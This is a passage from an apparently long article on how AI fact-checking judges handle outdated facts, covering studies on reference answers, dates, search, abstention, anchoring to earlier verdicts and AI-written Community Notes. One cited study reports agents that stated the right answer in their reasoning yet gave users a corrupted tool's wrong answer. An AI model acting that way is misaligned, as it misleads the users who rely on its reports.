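Ordinary web search helped less, and it also did poorly on events old enough for an earlier version of the law to apply. On 113 questions about such events, ChatGPT-5.2 got 47% of outcomes right with web search, 50% without tools and 73% with dated statutes. Models using web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower (out of 1) on events before late October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour the current text of a law.

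Statutes suit this remedy unusually well because each version has a start and end date. Every test question also stated when the events took place, which many real claims don't do.

### Grading against an answer the model doesn't believe

Many AI judges grade other systems' answers against a reference answer that the test's makers recorded as correct. When facts change, the makers update the reference, but the judge's own knowledge may be out of date. The judge may then rely on that knowledge even though the right answer is in its prompt.

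Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they know. They replaced correct references with wrong ones in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same question set, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who has never played football. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer, such as another goalkeeper. The judge then graded one answer that agreed with each reference and one that didn't. A judge that followed the reference would score 100%, one that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that graded by the true answer instead would score 0% after a swap.

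These are the results on FreshQA:

| Judge | Random swap: before | After | Plausible swap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 93.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The judges most often erred by rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference. When Lee and colleagues instead swapped in the judge's own answer to the question, accuracy hardly changed. So the judges could do the task, but failed when the reference conflicted with their knowledge.

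Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable, and call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that making a model larger doesn't help. Within the Qwen family, some larger models did worse than smaller ones. But models that reason before answering seem to avoid most of the weakness. Under random swaps, GPT-5 lost only 2.5 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 3.8, compared with 28.4 for the ordinary version. On science questions, where the true answers are well known, GPT-5 lost 2.3 points, but the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B still lost 13.8.

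Prompts that ask an older model to reason didn't work as well. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its loss on FreshQA's random swaps from 32.8 to 35.0 points, because the written reasoning let it rely more on its own knowledge. A stronger instruction to follow the reference cut the loss to 21.5 points.

The swapped answers were false, whereas an updated answer is true, so these figures don't measure how often a judge rejects a genuine update. The plausible swaps are closer to real updates, since a new minister is usually a politician, not a random name from a list. GPT-4o lost 8.4 points on those swaps, and the other judges in the table lost at most 1.7. Losses were also lowest on FreshQA's fast-changing questions, where a model's knowledge is weakest. A system that updates its references regularly can probably use a recent reasoning model to grade against them. The risk is highest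 for an update that sounds absurd, as the news about Maduro did.

### Does it help to tell the judge today's date?

The easiest fix is to put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives a model, but this can't supply a fact the model never learned. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, put the date in every prompt and asked seven model set-ups to check claims about 225 facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as a footballer's club. Each fact appeared in a true claim with the new value and a false claim with the old one. Without search, the models got 46% to 58% of their verdicts right, while random guessing would get 50%.

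A date might still help a model that has learned both an old and a new answer choose between them. Phan and Nguyen tested this on 80 of the Vietnamese wards, using questions that left out the old province. Of 12 models, 10 gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards, with reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt.

The same models did better when the question began with "as of" and the month and year. The share of answers giving only the old province fell for all eight models tested both ways, by 74 percentage points for GPT-6, although for seven of the eight it stayed between 10% and 86%. When reasoning was also switched on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Each figure comes from a single run, and Phan and Nguyen designed this part of the study after seeing their first results, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction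 of the change.

Leaving the model to look up the date is worse. When Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns the date, with reasoning off and no instruction to use it, five never called it. The sixth called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

Including a date in the question can also cause errors. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place wards that had not moved in neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 points. A model that learns only that things have changed may also revise answers that are still correct.

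A date in the system prompt may have a weak effect partly because a model represents the current year in more than one way. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states with the year its grammar implies. Given "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was". For years somewhere around the end of its training data, it switches to "is" or "will", and the year of the switch is its implied present. The researchers then put "The current year is" followed by a year in the system prompt of a small model trained on such prompts. Over 351 different years, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, while the implied year matched it 1.7% of the time.

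Those years ran from 1900 to 2250, and most are far from any date a fact-checker would use. When the prompt gave 2029, the implied year did move to 2029. The experiment therefore shows that a model's answer to "What year is it?" doesn't prove it is using that date in its reasoning. It doesn't show that a model ignores a date a year or two after its cutoff.

A fact-checking system should write the reference time into the claim it gives the judge, for example "As of December 5, 2026, US unemployment is 4.0%", even if the system prompt already states the date.

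### Does it help to make the judge search?

A model that decides for itself when to search will miss some claims that need a search. In the study by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the questions about recent news and on only 1% of general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. *Look It Up* (2025) tested the same decision, and according to Walters and colleagues, its four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it. Newer models may be better at deciding when to search.

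A question's wording affects whether a model searches. When news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time and Mistral Small 34%. Without a cue, the rates were 82% and 2%. A claim whose truth changes can lack such a cue, as "US unemployment is 4.0%" does.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that models are good at judging when search is unnecessary, based on their better answers to the prompts they chose not to search for. But those prompts may have been easier, and a high average can hide the few where a model needed to search but didn't.

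Forcing a search removes this risk and brings by far the largest gain of the usual fixes. In the experiment by Walters and colleagues, search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, using OpenAI's own web search, went from 55.7% to 97.5%.

The remaining errors often came from models that searched but read little of what they found. In August 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, got 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article. Luna searched in all 1,747 test conversations but opened no pages in 53.6% of them.

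When all the models worked from the same fixed search results, answers based only on search snippets were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Part of this gap reflects which models relied on snippets, since the weakest, qwen3-8b, opened no page in 76% of its searches. A more direct test used 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026. The table shows how often three models accepted a claim that named the old club. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

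| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results the model could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page, in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

qwen3-8b did worse with search than with no evidence, probably because the snippets for about 70% of the sports facts included the old club. The bottom row also covers genuine updates, which the swapped-reference experiment did not. Two of the three models accepted nearly all of these updates once the evidence was in the prompt.

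A designer can act on both problems without changing the model. The search query should ask for the fact without the claimed value, as in "PayPal chief executive August 2026", because a search for Chriss's name favours pages about Chriss. The date filter described in the last section should then remove expired pages, which could override what the judge correctly knows. An ordinary program should open the best of the remaining pages and put their text in the prompt.

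### Does it help to let the judge abstain?

The last of the usual fixes is to let the judge answer "not enough evidence". Models often do this for events that were not in their training data. Without tools, the five chatbots in the study by Pathirage and Srijomkwan declined to answer 43% to 77% of the questions about recent news, but at most 0.5% of the general-knowledge questions.

Stale knowledge is harder for a model to recognize than missing knowledge, because the model still has an answer. It can easily tell that it lacks the price of gold in New Delhi on a particular day, but it has a name for PayPal's chief executive, which may be out of date. Prior and colleagues told their models to reply with a fixed refusal if they lacked the information. Without tools, ChatGPT-5.1 refused none of the 115 questions about amended laws, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22.

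Abstaining also doesn't guarantee that the remaining verdicts are correct. In the claim checks by Walters and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash gave 385 verdicts when it could search. Without search it gave 194, and only 53.6% of those were right.

The answer format makes some difference. Walters and colleagues ended most prompts with a required answer line, which usually offered "cannot verify" as a choice. In a check without search, adding the line lowered the share of false claims that Luna accepted by 17.5 points compared with free prose. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra choice from that of the fixed format, but both are easy to include.

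When a judge with a search tool answers "not enough evidence," the program should run a search and ask again. Mistral Small, for example, abstained on 90 of the news questions it never searched for.

The program can also force the judge to abstain when it doesn't do so on its own. For any claim whose truth can change, the program can require the judge to cite a document that covers the claim's reference time, and replace the verdict with "not enough evidence" if the judge can't. On January 3, that rule would have blocked "That didn't happen", because no document from that day supported it.

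## Showing the judge the earlier verdict

A system that rechecks a claim usually still has the earlier verdict on file. For example, on December 5 the store holds "refuted, November 10" for "US unemployment is 4.0%". That verdict has expired, so a judge has to look at new evidence, and the designer has to decide whether to include the old verdict in the judge's prompt. Including it may stop a weak judge from replacing a verdict that still holds with a mistake, but if the verdict is stale, it may lead the judge back to the wrong answer.

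### The case for showing it

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Without help, the standard models scored a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers then gave each model summaries of the three, six or nine PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim, each summary ending with PolitiFact's verdict. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 with nine summaries. Built-in reasoning helped little, and web search helped some models much more than others.

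The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues is good evidence that models follow an earlier verdict when they see one, which is useful as long as the verdict still holds. It can't show, as they conclude, that these models mainly lack the right information and can reason well once they have it. The article about the claim being tested was among the first six summaries 98% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. The experiment also counted PolitiFact's stored label as the right answer, so a model that repeated a stale verdict would have been marked correct.

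### How earlier scores pull a judge

People's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in eight models that graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, a note presented the text as a revision and gave a random prior score below the pass mark of 4. With this note, seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average. Grades fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The note also included an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole drop.

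Their test with labels is closer to fact-checking. It used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. A small model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these without seeing the wrong label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. The small model had labelled the other 219 correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 an invented wrong label for each of these, its accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

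Telling the judge to ignore the earlier judgment gave mixed results. On the 219 items, GPT-4.1 with this warning was 74.4% accurate whether or not it saw a wrong label. But on a grading task, seeing the earlier score lowered its grades by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it.

Even a correct reference answer can make a judge less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave judges a news article and asked them to find errors in a summary of it. Having the article made the judges' complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. A verdict is more like a single right answer than a summary, so this finding is only a mild warning for fact-checkers.

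### A record with missing links

In the anchoring experiments, the researchers made up the misleading scores and labels, but a store of verdicts usually misleads because nobody has entered the latest change. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this situation with RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and related advice. New RFCs regularly replace old ones, and the publisher's index lists every replacement. For example, RFC 6342, on moving mobile networks to the newer internet addressing system, replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011, a month after RFC 6312 came out.

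The researchers picked 48 replacements. For each one they asked which document specified a topic as of some date, and they wrote four answers for the judge to check:

| Answer | What it cites | Correct? | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The replaced RFC, on a date after the replacement | No | Passing everything |
| Control | The new RFC, on the same date | Yes | Objecting to everything |
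| Date control | The replaced RFC, on a date before the new one existed | Yes | Objecting to any old document |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes | Objecting to any document that has a newer relative |

The judge always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and the newer RFC. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. Most versions of the prompt also included one line from an amendment record giving the status of the cited RFC. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason for its objection.

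The study compared the judges with a lookup, a program with no language model that flags whatever the record lists as replaced. With a complete record, the lookup caught all 48 faults and raised no false alarms. The judges did almost the same, catching 47 or 48 faults each. A test with a complete record therefore can't show whether the judge adds anything to the lookup.

The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The lookup catches none of these. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught, first from the two texts alone and then with the damaged record presented in four ways.

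| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding the "in force" line made every judge miss some faults it had caught from the texts, and no judge caught any new ones. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without objecting. When the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, the judges again caught fewer faults with the line added, falling from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. Half of the missing replacements were the same in both rounds, so the second round is only partly new evidence.

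The judges passed nearly every date control, so they weren't simply objecting to old documents. The controls had proved useful in a pilot, where the smaller model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults from the texts, about as many as the strongest judges, but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls.

### Which wording helped

The statement "No replacement recorded" was true of the damaged record, but it restored few catches, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Designers should expect little protection from writing "no newer verdict found" beside a stored verdict.

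Two other presentations each restored most of the catches that Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude had lost. One labeled the line an unverified note from an automated tagger. The other warned that the record was incomplete, so a document it listed as in force might have been replaced. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, since it had only eight catches to recover. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches.

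The false alarms also returned. With the plain "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini objected to none of the 48 decoys and Claude objected to four. With the warning, GPT-5.5 objected to eight, Gemini to six and Claude to seven, close to the eight, six and nine when they saw only the texts. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case would have had no reason to object more often. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few of the "updates" introduced a new version of a protocol, and a reader might reasonably prefer the newer document.

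In a later run, the researchers let judges report that the record and the evidence conflicted. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 missing replacements, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. For Gemini at least, the answer format explains some of the earlier failures to report a conflict. The option to report one is easy to add, but it doesn't replace a correct verdict, since even with it Gemini caught none of the 24.

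### How far the result carries

Shah and colleagues don't know why the judges followed the record. The judges may have relied on it because nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps, which is a defensible choice. They may also have given a short, explicit line more weight than a conclusion they had to draw from two abstracts, or treated the line as part of the question. The recovery after a warning fits the first explanation best, but each presentation was tested with only one wording.

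Models don't always defer to what they are given. The judges that graded against swapped reference answers often ignored the reference. But *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes 14 models that received corrupted results from a web search, a code runner or another model. On average, they adopted the corrupted results more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68% of the time with web search. Some stated the right answer in their reasoning and still gave the user the wrong one.

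The RFC study covers one collection and one kind of error, citing a document that another has entirely replaced. It rests on 36 different missing replacements, and newer versions of the three commercial models are already out. The researchers removed replacements at random, but real records often lack the most recent changes, which are the ones that make a verdict stale. RFCs also resemble their replacements unusually closely. The titles were nearly identical in 33 of the 48 pairs, and where they differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 faults from the texts and Gemma caught 2. A story about a minister's resignation looks very different from the article announcing the minister's appointment, so a judge could miss more changes in the news than it did here, even without a misleading record.

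### Three ways to run a recheck

A designer can choose among three arrangements:

- **Verdict shown.** The judge gets the claim, the new evidence and the earlier verdict, and its answer is final.
- **Verdict hidden.** The judge gets only the claim and the new evidence. Its answer replaces the earlier verdict.
- **Check, then compare.** The judge works without the earlier verdict. A program then compares its answer with the stored one, and if they differ, the system investigates the point in dispute.

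The RFC study did not test stored verdicts, but we can infer a rough comparison from its counts. If we treat each line of the damaged record as a stored verdict on the claim that a certain RFC is still current, the 48 faults are false claims and the 48 decoys are true ones. The stored verdict is wrong for 24 of the 96.

Take GPT-5.5. With the verdict shown, it misses 15 faults and raises no false alarms, which makes 15 errors. With the verdict hidden, it misses two faults and objects to eight decoys, which makes 10. If a program compares the hidden-verdict answers with the record, they differ on 32 claims:

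- 23 faults that the judge caught and the record missed
- 8 decoys that the judge wrongly flagged
- 1 fault that the judge missed and the record lists

On the other 64 claims the judge and the record agree, and they are right about 63. The same arithmetic for all four judges gives this table:

| Judge | Errors, verdict shown | Errors, verdict hidden | Disagreements to investigate | Errors on which judge and record agree |
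|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 11 | 33 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 20 | 30 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 25 | 23 | 25 | 11 |

The lookup alone would make 24 errors. Comparing its answer with the judge's leaves few undetected errors for the strongest judges, but it helps only if the system can settle the disagreements. If the system settled GPT-5.5's 32 disagreements by coin toss, it would end up with about 17 errors, more than from either showing the judge the earlier verdict or hiding it. To do better than hiding the verdict, it has to settle more than 72% of the disagreements correctly.

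When the judges could also read the newer RFC's notice that it replaced the older one, GPT-5.5 and Gemini caught all 24 faults in the pilot and did not wrongly object to any date controls. This suggests that the system should look for a source that states the change, instead of asking another model which verdict seems better.

The choice between showing and hiding the verdict also depends on how many of the rechecked verdicts are stale. With GPT-5.5's figures and both kinds of error weighted equally, hiding the verdict leads to fewer errors only if more than about 22% are stale. That assumes every true claim is as tricky as a decoy. If false alarms were as rare as on the answers that cited the new RFC (one in 48), the threshold would be about 3%. A system that rechecks verdicts when their risk of being stale reaches 10% falls between these figures, so its designer needs to measure false alarms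 on the system's own claims to decide.

Checking and then comparing is the best default for claims that matter, because it keeps the earlier verdict as evidence without letting it influence the judge. In the running example, the judge searches without knowing about the November verdict, finds 4.0% and returns "supported". The program then compares this result with the stored verdict, "refuted", which was based on 4.1%. The 4.1% is October's rate and the 4.0% is November's, so the program marks the stored verdict as stale. If both verdicts had cited November's rate but given different numbers, one of them would have rested on a misreading, and the system would need to open the release again.

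If the budget allows only one call and the designer decides to show the verdict, the prompt should include the verdict's date and evidence and a warning that it may be out of date. A warning of this kind helped three of the four judges in the RFC study, so the designer should test it on the judge in question.

### What can go wrong with an independent check

An independent check finds errors that a reviewer of the earlier work misses. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a system that writes finance and law questions with reference answers. To check each reference answer, a second AI agent works out its own from the same evidence without seeing the first, and a third agent compares them. The researchers took 133 defects found this way and gave a pair of inspectors the faulty analyses and the evidence. The inspectors identified 57% of the defects, came close on 11% and missed 32%. They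 did worst when an analysis was internally consistent but the evidence also supported another answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. A stale verdict shown with its original article is just as consistent. But the sample includes only defects that the independent check found, so it can't show whether the inspectors would have caught others that the check missed.

The independent agent in *VADE* received evidence that the first agent had selected. In one banking question this let an error through, because another official source supported a different answer. A recheck needs its own search, because a fact-checker that copied this arrangement would give the judge October's figure again, get "refuted" again and treat the agreement as confirmation.

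Hiding an earlier answer doesn't make a judge independent if the same model produced that answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images, then answer them again without seeing their first answers. Where the first answer was wrong, the second repeated or was compatible with the same error 79% of the time. Nothing had changed between the two attempts, so this is a harsher test than a recheck with new evidence. But a judge that answers from its training has no new evidence either, so a second opinion from it adds little.

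The models in *Verification Mirage* did better when the program used a disagreement only to decide what to examine. It turned the two conflicting answers into one specific question about the image, and a fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either answer. Another step then matched the new answer to the two conflicting ones. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, this method accepted an average of 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. The equivalent question for the unemployment claim is "What is the latest official rate, and which month does it cover?"

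A program that checks a judge's verdicts can overturn correct ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a fact-checker whose program replaced a verdict with "not enough evidence" if the judge's reply didn't back it up, for example because no passage was marked as supporting it. These rules lowered accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by six points. In one part of the study, the system wrongly returned "not enough evidence" for 34 claims. For 18 of these, the judge had all the evidence it needed and gave a definite verdict, but the rules overturned it.

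A comparison step that turned every disagreement into "not enough evidence" would have the same flaw. The rule that a judge must cite a document covering the claim's reference time could also have it, if the judge found the right document but filled in the form badly. The program should first ask the judge to correct its reply, and use "not enough evidence" only when no source settles the dispute.

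## Correcting verdicts that have already been published

A system can withdraw a verdict from its own store at once, but copies elsewhere stay in circulation. Facebook's software searches for duplicates of posts that fact-checkers have rated false. In March 2020, the company put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19, based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles, according to its own account in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). Each article led to an average of about 10,000 warnings, all of which may be out of date if the article is.

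### Four ways to treat an old verdict

Say a fact-checking site refuted "US unemployment is 4.0%" on November 10. After the December 4 release, its editors have four options.

| Option | What the page shows on December 5 | Argument for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | "Outdated", with the old rating and its date | Readers and programs can see that the rating no longer applies | The label doesn't give the current answer |
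| Rewrite | "Supported", based on 4.0% | The page answers the question people have now | Anyone who linked to the old verdict now cites the opposite |
| Archive | The old article under a notice, outside the site's database | Few people find it by accident, and the record survives | Nothing takes its place |
| Leave it with its date | "Refuted, November 10" | It was right about what people said that day | A reader or program that misses the date gets a wrong answer |

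Snopes changes a published rating to "Outdated" when later events have made the original rating irrelevant. One of its examples is a controversial law that has since been repealed. An AI judge that finds this label should run a new check, because the label doesn't show whether the claim is now true or false.

PolitiFact generally takes the last approach, basing its ratings on when someone made a statement and the information available then. The best argument for this is fairness to the speaker. Flipping the rating of the senator's December 2 claim that unemployment was 4.1% two days later would punish the senator for not knowing an unpublished figure. If ratings changed this way, a politician's record would also depend on the day someone looked it up.

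Leaving an old verdict unchanged works for readers who see the name and date beside the rating, but it works badly once a search result or a claim-matching system copies the rating without them. A site that leaves its verdicts unchanged should therefore put the date inside the rating and add a line on whether the claim holds today. Rewriting a verdict suits pages that answer an ongoing question, such as who runs PayPal, where nobody's honesty is at issue. The site should still keep the earlier versions.

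### The laboratory theory

PolitiFact has sometimes changed or withdrawn its published verdicts. On September 15, 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that COVID-19 came from "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day, Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated this claim "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating, on the grounds that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation.

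On May 17, 2021, PolitiFact added an editor's note to the fact-check. PolitiFact explained that its sources had included researchers who asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that more people now disputed this. It removed the fact-check from its database until it could do a more thorough review. It called the claim it had checked unsupported by evidence and in dispute, and kept the full original article below the note.

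The virus's origin had not changed, so this was closer to a revised jobs figure than to a stale verdict. PolitiFact's timing rule, read literally, would have let the verdict stand, because it rested on what researchers were saying in September 2020. Withdrawing it still seems right, because the rule exists to keep speakers from being judged by later events, and here the doubt was about the fact-checkers' own evidence. The new position was much closer to "not enough evidence" than to "supported", so a judge that took the withdrawal as proof of the theory would be wrong.

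The editor's note on the archived page works better for human readers than for programs. The headline still includes the word "debunked", and the "Pants on Fire" ruling is still at the end, far from the note. Many retrieval systems split pages into passages, and one that fetched only the last passage would return the withdrawn verdict with no warning. An archive should repeat the note beside the old rating.

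Facebook went beyond labelling on February 8, 2021, when it added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it removes. It warned that it might also remove groups, pages and accounts that kept sharing claims on the list. It dropped the "man-made" claim from the list on May 26, nine days after PolitiFact's note, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts.

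The announcement was two sentences long and didn't mention the posts or accounts that Facebook had already removed. Facebook could have reached some of the people affected, because since 2020 it had been notifying users who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later took down, as Rosen describes. A platform that keeps a record of those users can notify them again when it reverses a verdict. Removal is harder to undo than a label, which is a good reason to label claims that are still under investigation and save removal for claims that could cause immediate harm.

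### How Community Notes handles time

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The writer of a note must classify the post as misleading or not misleading and can tick reasons, two of which concern time. The names of these two reasons in X's data appear in notes reproduced on the website Birdwatch Archive (2024).

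| Data field | Classification of the post | Meaning | Can X display the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| misleadingOutdatedInformation | Misleading | The information was already out of date when someone posted it | Yes, if raters find it helpful |
| notMisleadingOutdatedButNotWhenWritten | Not misleading | The post was right at the time and is out of date now | No |

These fields distinguish claims that were wrong when made from claims that later events made outdated, which few fact-checking systems do. But X never displays notes that call a post "not misleading". In December 2024, one contributor used the second field in a note that began "NNN", which stands for "Note Not Needed" according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). Only other contributors could see the note. Readers who find an outdated post get no warning unless someone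 classifies it as misleading, which is unfair to an author who was right when they posted.

The notes can also go out of date. Birdwatch Archive (2025) includes the time each note was written, but no date on which it stops being true. X recalculates a note's status as new ratings come in, so ratings can remove a note, but X normally locks the status two weeks after the note's creation.

Suppose someone posts "US unemployment is 4.0%" on November 10, and a note appears the same day: "False. The latest official rate is 4.1%." The note's status locks on November 24. On December 4 the post becomes true, but the note stays underneath it. If the note's writer had put "October's rate, published on November 6, was 4.1%", the note would still be accurate. Naming the period is the easiest way to prevent this problem.

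The disappearance of a Community Note on X doesn't mean that the note was wrong or out of date. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, contributors with views similar to its writer's rated it up, and those with opposing views rated it down. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. The study did not check how many of the notes that disappeared had become inaccurate. An AI judge that cites a note should therefore save the note's text, status and date, and then check the sources it links to.

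One note can also cover many posts. A contributor can mark a note as being about an image, and X shows it on every post its system identifies as containing the same image. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* quotes X as saying it set the matching to favour precision, so it will miss some copies. X later extended this to videos, as Social Media Today reported. AI writers with a strong record can write such notes too, but X adds them to matching posts only after raters agree that the note would help on all of them.

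Linking one note to every post with the same picture works well when the note says when and where the picture was taken, because those facts are the same for every copy. A note about the situation in the picture is riskier. For example, "This bridge is closed" will be wrong on every matching post once the bridge reopens, although withdrawing the note removes it from all of those posts at once.

### The No Kings note

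X can't withdraw screenshots of a note. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests against President Trump. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. Raters never approved the note, so only some X users could see it, but people took screenshots of it. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim and later deleted the post. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the BBC and the ratings company NewsGuard confirmed the video was from that month's protest.

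The approval process worked as designed, but the screenshot made a rejected draft look like a finding. The bot eventually posted an acknowledgment of its mistake and a picture of the incorrect note. A system that shows drafts to anyone should print "unapproved draft" and the date across the text, so that copies include both.

CJR also found AI notes with the kind of stale facts that come from training data. Raters rejected one that described a September 2025 incident as happening after Trump's presidency had ended, and another that called the sitting president a private citizen.

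### How many notes AI now writes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that from then until March 2026 they wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes, and accounted for 13.9% of the notes that X displayed. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

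Most AI-written Community Notes come from X itself. In June, X's Community Writer, an AI system that runs several accounts, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's staff. By September, the system's six accounts were writing 55% of all helpful notes and more than 90% of the notes by AI writers, DiResta reported in *Briefing* (2026). Human raters still decide which notes X displays, but 88% of all notes are waiting for enough ratings.

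Community Writer tries to revise a note one hour and three hours after proposing it if the note hasn't yet reached helpful status, and it deletes proposed notes that early ratings suggest will fail. The revisions stop once X displays the note. Miller and colleagues describe no step that rechecks a displayed note when the facts change, which stale verdicts require. Since one operator now writes most of the displayed notes, that operator could add this check. It already has the text and sources of every note it wrote, and X's interface lets AI writers delete their notes.

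The wording of a note can change too. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that since February 2026, X's chatbot Grok has drafted Collaborative Notes and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. Anyone who quotes such a note should record the time.

AI writers also handle this problem poorly. R Street Institute found that they can submit only notes that call a post misleading, so they can't use the field for posts that were right when written. They also cite outdated information as a reason less than human writers do. AI writers may be slow to learn that the facts have changed, too. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a note writer for US elections that often can't read state and local government websites because they block automated visitors. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker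 to publish the same information elsewhere.

### When a false claim becomes true

Correction systems are much better at recording that a claim is false than that it is true. Wack and Warren (*Fact-check?*, 2026) collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether something was true. After they excluded replies and posts that had been deleted, 29,294 questioned posts remained. Grok called 19,042 of these true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true".

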